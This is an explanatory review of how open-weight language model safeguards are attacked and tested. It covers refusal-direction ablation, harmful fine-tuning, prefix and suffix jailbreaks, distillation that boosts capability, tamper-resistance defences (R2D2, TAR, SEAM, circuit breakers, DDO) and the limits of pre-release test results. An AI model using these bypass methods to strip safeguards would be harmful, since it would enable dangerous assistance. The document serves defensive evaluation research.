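These attacks probably work because refusal depends on something small that is shared across many kinds of request. In Llama 2, refusal depended largely on the opening of the answer, and in many models a single direction in the activations accounts for much of it. Training on one kind of request can therefore switch off refusals for many others. Developers could try to make refusals depend on more than this, and a later section discusses whether safeguards trained to survive tampering do any better.

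### Making old weights more capable

Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker access only to abilities the model already has. But those abilities also depend on how people train the model after pretraining, and those training methods keep improving after the weights are public.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. DeepSeek also compiled about 800,000 examples, most of them showing step-by-step reasoning, and fine-tuned six existing Qwen and Llama models on them (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Training one model on another's answers is called distillation.

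The largest of the six was Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had released the month before. Meta reported that it scored 50.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. DeepSeek reported a score of 65.2% after distillation. The two companies ran the test differently, which may explain some of the gap, but 15 points is a large difference for a model that was only weeks old and whose pretraining hadn't changed.

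An attacker may not need 800,000 examples. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on just 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. The training took about seven GPU-hours. The model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 49.0% to 56.6%. On AIME 2024, a 30-question American mathematics competition, its score rose from 8 correct answers to 15. Making the model think for longer before answering, which needs no extra training, added another two.

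The 1,000 examples probably taught the model to work through a problem in steps and check the result, which helped it use mathematics it already knew. They are unlikely to have taught it much new mathematics. This kind of gain is called elicitation, and it means that the original scores understated what the weights could do.

DeepSeek's larger training set leaves more room for new material. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5 32B directly with reinforcement learning, without examples from R1, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. The teacher's quality therefore mattered a lot, and someone improving an old model in 2026 can choose from much better teachers than R1.

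This is closest to an improved attack, although it doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of new attack. Distillation is about ten years old, so the mechanism was well known when Meta released Llama 2 in 2023. But no tester could have distilled R1 into Llama 2 then, because R1 didn't exist. The improvement came from outside attack research. DeepSeek was trying to make useful models, and most people who use the distilled versions want help with tasks such as mathematics and programming.

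An attacker can combine the two kinds of fine-tuning. Three of the 15 models that Russinovich and colleagues attacked were Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. Their attack used GRPO, an algorithm that DeepSeek invented to improve mathematical reasoning and also used to train R1. Distillation alone may also weaken refusals, as training on harmless data did for Llama 2.

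### What this does to a test score from release day

Before a release, a developer may test whether a model can help with dangerous tasks, such as developing a biological weapon. If $s(\theta, e)$ is the score that weights $\theta$ achieve with elicitation method $e$, and $E_t$ is the set of methods known at time $t$, the best score that anyone could get at that time is

$$S_t(\theta) = \max_{e \in E_t} s(\theta, e)$$

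A frozen model's weights don't change, but the set of known attack methods grows. People rarely forget a published method, so $S_t$ can stay the same or rise but shouldn't fall. A score measured at release is at best equal to $S_t$ on that day, and it is lower if the testers missed an existing method.

If a hypothetical rule in December 2024 had required extra precautions for models scoring above 60% on GPQA Diamond, Llama 3.3 70B would have been exempt, since it scored almost ten points below the threshold. A month later, anyone could have downloaded a version that scored above it. Meta's score was still accurate, but it measured what the weights could do with Meta's training methods.

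Murphy and colleagues argue that releasing any model people can fine-tune means also releasing its "evil twin", which is just as capable but has no safeguards. For an open-weight model, this may be too optimistic, because the harmful version can become more capable than the one the developer tested.

Testers can narrow the gap by fine-tuning the model themselves with the best methods and data available, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They can also leave a margin below the level they consider dangerous. It is unclear how large this margin should be, because gains on mathematics and science questions don't translate directly into gains on tasks such as laboratory work.

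### Where fine-tuning falls short

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at other tasks. Volkov concludes that the attack on Llama 3 didn't compromise performance, but the standard method lowered the 8B model's maths score from 76.0% to 67.6% and the 70B model's from 91.6% to 87.0%. The tests used small samples, so some of the drop may be noise. After the single-request attack, gpt-oss-20b's score for following precise instructions fell from 0.69 to 0.59, although its general knowledge score rose. GPT-4.1 mini lost general knowledge when Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned it, but the other OpenAI models they tested mostly didn't. An attacker can limit the damage by training several versions and keeping the best.

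Suitable data is a bigger obstacle, at least for adding capability. Mathematics problems with reliable answers are easy to collect, and a computer can check whether a program runs. Checking whether instructions for making a pathogen would work is much harder, and examples full of mistakes would teach the model those mistakes. So attackers can probably improve a model's hacking more easily than its help with biology, though better general reasoning may improve both.

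The original weights also limit what fine-tuning can achieve. DeepSeek used the same reasoning examples to train all six of its distilled models, but the 8B Llama scored 49.0% on GPQA Diamond, 16 points below the 70B version.

Fine-tuning is least useful to an attacker when the model lacks the knowledge they want. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, which is expensive to repeat. Volkov estimates that pretraining the original 65B Llama would have taken a single GPU more than 116 years, compared with 45 minutes to remove the refusals from Llama 3 70B. An attacker could still teach the model a narrow subject by training it on specialist documents, but they would have to find those documents first.

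Russinovich and colleagues may have run into this limit when they attacked an image generator. They trained it on sexual requests, and the share of those requests that produced harmful images rose from 56% to nearly 90%. The effect on violent and disturbing images was smaller and less consistent, whereas training the language models on one request had affected almost every category. They suggest that the image model had never properly learned some of the concepts, so removing its safeguards wasn't enough. Developers can try to create such gaps on purpose by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which a later section discusses.

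When a model scores low on a dangerous-capability test, testers therefore need to find out why. A later training method may fix the problem for a few dollars if the model had learned the relevant facts but reasoned badly, whereas the low score is likely to last longer if the model lacked those facts.

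## Do safeguards built against known attacks resist other ones?

Developers can train a model to resist an attack they know about, as Meta did with many-shot prompting before it released Llama 3. Several research teams have hardened open-weight models against one kind of attack, and other researchers have then tried something else on them. Each case is a small natural experiment in how far protection extends beyond the attack its designers had in mind. (A later section covers studies that try to predict success against held-out attacks.)

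### R2D2 and the suffix attack

*HarmBench* tested a training method called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) on Mistral 7B in early 2024. The method was designed to stop GCG, the suffix search that Zou and colleagues had used on Llama 2. Finding one suffix took about 20 minutes on a model of this size, so starting from scratch at every training step would have been too slow. Instead, R2D2 kept a pool of 180 attack prompts. Each step used GCG to improve a few of them against the current model, then trained the model to resist the improved versions.

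For an attack prompt $x$, the training tries to make this quantity small:

$$-\log\bigl(1 - P(\text{agreeing opening} \mid x)\bigr) - \log P(\text{refusal} \mid x)$$

An opening that agrees adds about 2.3 to the total if its probability is 0.9, but about 0.01 if its probability is 0.01. The team also trained the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.

GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the hardened model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B. But on the same benchmark, PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded on 48%, and a similar attack that explores several rewrites at once succeeded on 61%. The hardened model still resisted every attack better than a comparable model without the defence, so some of the protection carried over. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, and the team suggested training against several different kinds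 of attack.

Andriushchenko and colleagues then looked for a weakness specific to R2D2. The template they had used on Llama 2 succeeded on 8% of 50 requests to R2D2, and on 12% with a suffix found by random search. They reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one prompt structure, a request followed by a suffix, so they replaced the template with a prompt that gives the model an example of harmful behaviour to imitate. The new prompt succeeded on 90% of requests by itself and on 100% with random search.

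The 61% came from different requests and a different judge, so it isn't a fair baseline for the 100%. But Andriushchenko and colleagues used the same requests and judge for all four of their results, so the change of format clearly caused the difference between them. Attacks that show a model a few examples of compliance date from 2023, so the mechanism was already known when R2D2 appeared. A tester might still not have guessed how sensitive R2D2 would be to it, because the same prompt worked less well on Llama 2.

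### Simulating fine-tuning: TAR

While R2D2 was a defence against prompts, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) tried to defend against fine-tuning. Its method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. Each round fine-tunes the current model for 64 steps, measures how unsafe the result is, and then adjusts the weights from before the simulated attack so that a similar attack would achieve less. The main experiments used 750 rounds.

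If $\theta$ stands for the weights, the training tries to make this quantity small:

$$\lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\bigl[L_{\text{unsafe}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\bigr] + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{benign}}(\theta)$$

$L_{\text{unsafe}}$ measures how unsafe the model is, on average, after a simulated attack. $L_{\text{benign}}$ measures how much worse the model has become on harmless text. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the two.

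The results depended on the choice of $L_{\text{unsafe}}$. When the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's training go badly, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps, and the simulated attacker quickly recovered. Rewarding the attacked model for spreading its probabilities widely over possible next tokens in hazardous text worked better, and the resistance eventually lasted for all 64 steps.

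Researchers tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of them different from the ones simulated in its training. Without a defence, the model scored 70.5% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%. The TAR version averaged 35.2% after the attacks, while models each protected by one of four other methods averaged 61% to 66%. But TAR also reduced the model's score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

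TAR did less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded on an average of 63.9% of requests to the TAR version and 72.5% to the ordinary Llama 3 8B.

### Running the same attacks again

Averaging results across attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. Suppose 20 of 26 attacks leave the biology score at 25% and the other six raise it to 65% (invented numbers). The average is about 34%, close to the result for TAR, but an attacker who used one of the six would reach 65%.

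In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* how much the results of a single attack can vary. They ran three of the fine-tuning attacks from the TAR paper five times each on the published TAR model, changing only the random seed. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. In the new runs, each attack's best score was above 60%.

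The original figures all fell within the range of the new results, so there is no sign that Tamirisa and colleagues reported them incorrectly. The researchers had apparently seen some of the attacker's worse runs.

Qi and colleagues found the same problem with RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations for harmful questions towards random noise. Its designers' code kept the attack's training examples in a fixed order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the most successful runs at two of the three training speeds made the defended Llama 2 7B about as harmful as the undefended one.

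Other small changes helped the attacker. Attacks worked more reliably when run with a widely used training program than with the code written for the original tests. Training the TAR model on biology text it was meant to remember largely restored the knowledge that TAR was supposed to remove. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and that attackers had used on Llama 2 in 2023, also largely broke TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues had found this themselves but, according to Qi and colleagues, didn't emphasise it in their security claims.

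The safeguard in an early version of the TAR model failed without an attack. The model's biology score rose from about 25% to more than 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama 3's normal chat format. The next version fixed this, but it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and its score on a school maths test fell from 74.4% to nearly zero.

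Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, such as certifying that a home safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The claims for TAR have become narrower. Qi and colleagues cite a claim of resistance to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, while the current version of the TAR paper refers to hundreds. In their review, Casper and colleagues similarly put the best resistance confirmed by outside testers at several hundred steps.

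### Making harmful training backfire: SEAM

As Kuo and colleagues explain, SEAM (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's other abilities, leaving the attacker with a model that complies but isn't much use.

The method relies on gradients, which describe how a small change to each weight would affect a loss (a measure of error). Let $g_h$ be the gradient for harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient for harmless ones. SEAM trains the model to make their cosine similarity as low as possible:

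$$\cos(g_h, g_b) = \frac{g_h^\top g_b}{\lVert g_h \rVert\, \lVert g_b \rVert}$$

At −1, the two gradients point in opposite directions. If an attacker takes a small training step of size $\eta$ to lower the loss on harmful answers, the loss on harmless answers changes by about $-\eta\, g_h^\top g_b$. For example, if $g_h$ is (3, 4), $g_b$ is (−3, −4) and $\eta$ is 0.01, the loss on harmful answers falls by about 0.25 and the loss on harmless answers rises by the same amount.

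SEAM also trains the model to refuse and to make harmful answers less likely. But the model is damaged only if the attacker follows the harmful gradient. Ablation avoids this damage because it compares average activations and erases the difference between them, without following that gradient.

### What happened when researchers tried ablation

Kuo and colleagues trained their own SEAM and TAR versions of Llama 3.1 8B, then ablated the refusal direction in each and in the ordinary model. The table shows the attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests before and after ablation.

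| Requests | Ordinary model | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection on AdvBench and HarmBench. The damage it is meant to cause to the model's general abilities didn't happen either. In a separate test using a single edit, the model's general knowledge score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

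These success rates favor the attacker because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 configurations of the edit, varying the layer and the strength, and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. Against SEAM, ablation still succeeded on 96% of AdvBench and 93% of HarmBench with ten configurations chosen by testing them on other requests. With the best of these configurations alone, the rates were 84% and 8%, respectively. A single configuration picked at random succeeded on about 5% of either set, so a tester who tried ablation only once could easily have concluded that SEAM resisted it.

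TAR's results are harder to interpret because the paper gives conflicting attack success rates for the full search: 33% and 77% on HarmBench, and 62% and 68% on AdvBench. The higher HarmBench figure is more plausible, because the paper also reports that ten preselected configurations reached 61%, which would be impossible if all 96 together reached only 33%. The TAR model already answered 29% of the HarmBench requests before any attack.

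TAR resisted better than SEAM, particularly on BeaverTails, but this may be partly because it was a weaker model. Its general knowledge score was 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model. Kuo and colleagues suggest another explanation, that TAR keeps the activations for harmful and harmless requests further apart. They simulated much shorter attacks during training than Tamirisa and colleagues did, so the original TAR might have done better.

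Combining attacks can reveal weaknesses that separate tests miss. On a 3B Llama model with SEAM, writing the start of the answer for the model raised the success rate on BeaverTails from 3% to 20%, and ablation raised it to 41%. Using both raised it to 80%.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ablation substantially increased harmful answers, as did malicious system prompts combined with prewritten openings. It also reports similar problems in three other models, including a 1B Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard.

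Arditi and colleagues published the ablation method in June 2024, two months before TAR first appeared and about eleven months before SEAM. Neither defence was tested against it, although it was already known. Two months was little time for the TAR team to react, and both defences were designed only to resist fine-tuning, so the results don't contradict their designers' aims. But they undermine the idea that a "tamper-resistant" model is therefore safe to release.

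### Circuit breakers and partial protection

Some defences do protect against attacks they weren't trained on. Circuit breakers, also from 2024, change how a model processes harmful requests by training its activations towards right angles with those the original model would have produced.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) tested circuit breakers against ablation on Llama 3 8B. The attack succeeded on 85.1% of requests to the ordinary model and 1.1% of requests to the model with circuit breakers.

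Circuit breakers protected some models much better than others. They cut the success rate of ablation from more than 80% to 0% on Yi 1.5 9B and to 6.5% on GLM-4 9B. On Qwen3 8B, ablation still succeeded on 77.6% of requests, compared with 90.7% without circuit breakers, and on Gemma 2 9B the defence made almost no difference. Muhamed and colleagues tried only three to five settings per model, and they were comparing circuit breakers with a defence of their own, so more careful tuning might have improved the results.

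Circuit breakers also failed against fine-tuning. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 8B model protected by circuit breakers, jailbreak prompts succeeded on an average of 84.8% of requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model after the same attacks. A developer who looked only at the ablation result on Llama 3 would have been badly misled about the defence.

### Training against ablation

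After breaking TAR and SEAM, Kuo and colleagues proposed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), a defence that, like TAR, simulates an attack during training. ART finds the layer where erasing the refusal direction would do the most harm, makes that edit temporarily, and then adjusts the original weights so that the edited model is less likely to give harmful answers.

On a 1B Gemma model, ART reduced the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM reduced the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR reduced it from 76% to 55%. On its own, ART also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

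Like the defences it was meant to improve, ART did not protect against an attack it wasn't built for. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the success rate of ablation from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning succeeded 76.8% of the time with ART and 76.6% without it. Combining ART with TAR gave some protection against both attacks, lowering the success rate to 67% for ablation and 43% for fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues tested ART with the same kind of single-layer edit that it simulates, so an attacker who adapts to it could probably succeed more often.

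Muhamed and colleagues designed Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) to mislead the attacker. It changes only a few of the model's artificial neurons (small units inside each layer). When the model reads a harmful request, these neurons add a large signal at right angles to the refusal direction. An attacker who looks for the refusal direction in the usual way then finds mostly the decoy.

If the real difference is $r$ and the decoy adds $u$ at right angles to it, the angle $\phi$ between the refusal direction and the direction the attacker finds satisfies

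$$\cos \phi = \frac{\lVert r \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert r \rVert^2 + \lVert u \rVert^2}}$$

If the decoy is ten times as strong as the real difference, the attacker's direction is about 84 degrees away from the real one (a cosine of about 0.1).

Ablation can still remove refusals when decoys are at a large angle to the refusal direction. On Llama 3 8B, decoys in random directions at right angles to it reduced ablation's success rate only from 85.1% to 72.3%. Muhamed and colleagues reduced it to 1.8% by optimising the decoys against a simulated ablation attack. Each optimisation run took about two minutes on one graphics processor, though finding good settings required several runs. Across six model families, their method, DDO, kept the success rate of ordinary ablation below 10%.

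They then compared DDO with other defences on Llama 3 8B, including ReFAT, which trains a model to keep refusing while its refusal direction is being erased, and RepBend, which reshapes the model's activations. The repeated ablation attack in the table adapts to the defence. It finds and erases a direction, then searches the altered model for another, for up to eight rounds. The table gives its highest success rate in any round.

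| Defence | Ordinary ablation | Automated weight edits | Repeated ablation | Suffix search (GCG) | Rewritten requests (PAIR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | – | 27.7% | 55.1% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 30.6% | 30.0% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 0.6% | 38.8% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 1.7% | 37.5% |

A safeguard can fail even against an attack closely related to the one it was built to stop. ReFAT, which simulates ablation during training, nearly stopped the ordinary version of that attack. But when a program searched for the best way to edit a direction out of the weights, the attack succeeded almost as often as it did with no defence.

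Protection against one attack can also extend to a very different one. DDO was built to stop ablation, but it also reduced the success rate of GCG from 27.7% to 1.7%. Muhamed and colleagues think this is because suffix attacks such as GCG suppress the same refusal signal that ablation erases. This fits with earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that an attack suffix weakened that signal in a small Qwen model. DDO helped less against PAIR, which changes the meaning of the request. However, protecting the refusal signal does not guarantee resistance to suffix attacks, since ReFAT also protects it but did nothing to stop GCG.

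None of the defences held up well against repeated ablation. The 65% for DDO comes from a version with eight groups of decoys, while the other figures in that row come from a version with a single decoy neuron in each changed layer. Using more groups makes it harder to erase all the decoys but weakens each decoy. If eight decoys share a fixed total strength equally, each has only $1/\sqrt{8}$, or about 35%, of the strength of a single decoy. In one experiment, going from one group to four raised the success rate of ordinary ablation from 10% to 27%.

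Repeated ablation does make the model worse at conversation. After eight rounds, the model with DDO scored 5.82 out of 10 for conversation quality, compared with 7.89 for the original Llama 3 8B. That drop may be enough to discourage a casual user, but the model was still coherent.

DDO's threat model excludes two kinds of attacker who matter a great deal for open-weight models. It assumes that nobody has a copy of the model from before the decoys were added, so DDO can't protect a model that is already public. It also assumes that the attacker won't fine-tune the model, although fine-tuning is a cheap and well-known way to remove refusals.

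## What does passing a pre-release test certify?

Every pass on a safety test applies only under certain conditions, and people who quote the result usually leave most of them out. SEAM, for example, could have looked resistant under a single ablation setting.

### The full claim

The gpt-oss model card describes a typical pre-release test. OpenAI put known jailbreaks into harmful requests and had a language model grade the answers. Between 96% and 98% of gpt-oss-20b's answers were acceptable, depending on the type of request, and OpenAI described both gpt-oss models as "relatively robust to known jailbreaks".

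Written out in full, a pass means that on a certain date, certain testers ran a set of attacks $A$ with a budget $b$ on a set of requests $Q$. A judge $J$ scored the answers, and no attack's success rate exceeded the threshold $\tau$:

$$\max_{a \in A}\ \text{ASR}(\theta, a, b, Q, J) \le \tau$$

The weights $\theta$ stay the same in a frozen copy, but everything else can go out of date.

| Part of the claim | What can change after the test |
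|---|---|
| Attacks ($A$) | Researchers publish new attacks and improve old ones |
| Budget ($b$) | Computing gets cheaper, and an attacker can keep trying for years |
| Testers | Later attackers can copy published methods and get help from better AI models |
| Requests ($Q$) | New harmful uses appear, such as attacks on software that didn't exist before |
| Judge ($J$) | A better judge may find harmful answers that the old one missed |
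| Threshold ($\tau$) | People may change their minds about how much risk to accept |

OpenAI's figures for gpt-oss-20b are still an accurate record of how the older jailbreaks performed, even though later attacks got far more harmful answers from the model. "Known jailbreaks" means those known when OpenAI ran the test, so a reader in 2026 would be wrong to include the ones discovered since.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. It recommends more cautious triggers for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a developer can't add safeguards to them after release.

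### No failures in 300 attempts

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts to get a harmful answer and all of them fail. The true success rate $p$ may still be above zero, since the chance of 300 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the safeguards fail in less than about 1% of attempts. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

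A rate of 1% is not very reassuring for an open-weight model. If the true rate were at the bound, an attacker who also made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The attempts also have to be independent. If the tester drew 100 answers to each of three requests, and the model always responded to a given request in the same way, the test would contain only three pieces of evidence. The upper bound would be $1 - 0.05^{1/3}$, or about 63%. Real models give more varied answers than this, so the right figure would lie between 63% and the bound for 300 independent attempts.

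A bigger problem is that the bound covers only attacks drawn from the same distribution as the tester's. Suppose that a share $w$ of later attempts use a different attack class, which succeeds at a rate $q$. The overall success rate is then

$$p_{\text{later}} = (1-w)\,p + w\,q$$

The test puts an upper bound of about 1% on $p$ but none on $q$. An attacker who hears about a better class of attack will use it every time, so $w$ becomes 1 and $p$ drops out of the formula. Running another 10,000 attempts of the old kind would give a more precise value of $p$ but no information about $q$.

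The gap between $p$ and $q$ can be very large. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. When they asked directly for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, the model complied 0.3% of the time. When they used a prefix attack, writing the opening of the model's answer with the same short text every time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. Prefix attacks were already years old, so a tester could have included them, but no number of direct requests would have revealed the weakness.

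The same caution applies to hosted models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", though this refers to tests of the model's own conduct rather than of jailbreaks.

### What a mathematical proof can guarantee

A formal certificate is a proof that a system behaves in a certain way for every input of a given kind. Unlike a test, it can cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they produce inputs of that kind. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called erase-and-check, which provides such a certificate for harmful prompts.

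The method uses a filter, a separate program that labels text as harmful or safe. The method runs the filter on the whole prompt, then removes tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each removal, until it has removed $d$ tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the method rejects the prompt.

Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request $P$ that the filter recognises and adds a suffix $\alpha$ of up to $d$ tokens. One of the shortened versions will be exactly $P$, so the filter will catch it. It makes no difference whether the attacker found the suffix with GCG, random search or a method from 2030. In the paper's theorem, each function gives 1 for harmful and 0 for safe, and $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over harmful requests:

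$$\mathbb{E}_P[\text{erase-and-check}(P + \alpha)] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_P[\text{filter}(P)] \qquad \text{for all } |\alpha| \le d$$

The method therefore catches at least as many requests with a suffix as the filter catches without one. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens, and the method covers all of them in 21 checks.

Kumar and colleagues only had to run the filter on ordinary harmful requests to find the guaranteed detection rate. A filter based on Llama 2 recognised 92% of 520 requests, and a smaller classifier trained for the purpose recognised all of 120. Because those 120 requests are only a sample, the classifier could still miss up to 2.5% of similar requests, by the same calculation as before. Its training examples came from the same collection as the test requests, so that limit may not hold for other kinds of requests. The proof will remain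 valid, but the filter might become outdated as new kinds of harmful requests appear.

Wider guarantees require more computation. The suffix version checks only seven versions of a prompt to guard against six added tokens. If the attacker can scatter those tokens anywhere, the method must check every combination of up to six deletions, or 768,212 versions of a 30-token prompt. In the experiments, the small classifier took an average of 28 seconds per prompt to protect against six scattered tokens, compared with 0.3 seconds for two. More checks also mean more chances to reject a harmless prompt by mistake, although the classifier still accepted at least 98% of the safe prompts.

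Even the most general version covers only added tokens, and only up to a limited length. Removing tokens from a reworded or translated request won't recover the original $P$, because the request doesn't contain it. Many-shot prompts add thousands of tokens, while the longest addition in these experiments was 30 tokens.

The certificate covers a model with a filter in front of it, but an attacker who has the weights can run the model without the filter. The proof is still correct for the filtered model and doesn't apply to the unfiltered one. A certificate for the weights themselves would have to cover all changes up to some size, and the attacker could make a larger change.

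### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI also ran a test that assumed the model's refusals would fail. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, then measured what it could do.

The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but who could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This attacker is much stronger than those in most published fine-tuning attacks. The researchers also used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which few attackers could match.

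The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly 0% without reducing its general abilities. They spent the rest of the work making it more capable.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They compared it with a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 without refusals and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

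On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four internal tests and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, ran four more tests and found that the fine-tuned version performed about as well as o3 on average.

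OpenAI didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models or give them the same tools, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it probably was. The result therefore supports OpenAI's conclusion that the release would add little biological risk beyond what was already available, but it doesn't rank the models fairly.

The comparison also changed during the study. OpenAI first used DeepSeek R1 as the main open-weight comparison, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found that they were competitive with it. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was as capable as before but now added less to what was already available. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

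For hacking, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable programs. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions. They also tested the model on five simulated computer networks.

The training barely helped. The score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. No model broke into any of the networks without hints. The paper implies that some attempts succeeded with hints, but the model card reports none that did. Removing refusals gained nothing because the original model had never refused these tasks. When given a browser, the fine-tuned model didn't try to use it 74% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach.

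The hacking test counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts worked. To estimate what a more patient attacker could do, the researchers fitted a curve for the share of challenges solved within $k$ attempts:

$$\text{share solved} = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, the attempts are independent, and a smaller $\alpha$ means that repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way. They estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts, but the exact number doesn't mean much because it is extrapolated well beyond the data. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public source code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

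The pass certifies that in 2025, OpenAI's researchers, using the company's best methods, did not bring gpt-oss-120b up to the High level in either field. This is far more informative than a refusal rate. Later attacks that only remove refusals don't contradict this result, because the researchers had already removed the refusals. Someone would have to make the model considerably more capable to overturn it.

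The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some of gpt-oss's potential. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were basic, and they didn't try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Better training methods might also fix the general weaknesses behind the model's hacking failures, but when the researchers trained it on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, its hacking score didn't improve.

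OpenAI had an interest in passing its own test, so it asked SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. It didn't fully adopt a recommendation to use a stronger setup in every test, with the model choosing the best of several attempts. OpenAI had tried this in some of the hacking tests and expected little further gain.

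### What other developers have reported

Few developers have published anything comparable. Casper and colleagues examined the reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI reported testing its model against tampering. The reports for Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 didn't mention such tests, and neither did any of the reports they reviewed on image and video generators. Some of these companies may have run tests without publishing them, but outsiders can't rely on an unpublished test or tell which attacks it included.

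At least one more developer has since reported a worst-case study. In July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its report *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case abilities, and early access for four outside organisations. One of them, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous chemical, biological, nuclear and hacking abilities. The model's Hugging Face page, *Inkling-NVFP4*, adds that the company tested versions with their refusals suppressed to estimate what the model could do without safeguards.

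The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Like part of OpenAI's conclusion, this depends on which other models people can download, so it does not establish that the model is harmless.

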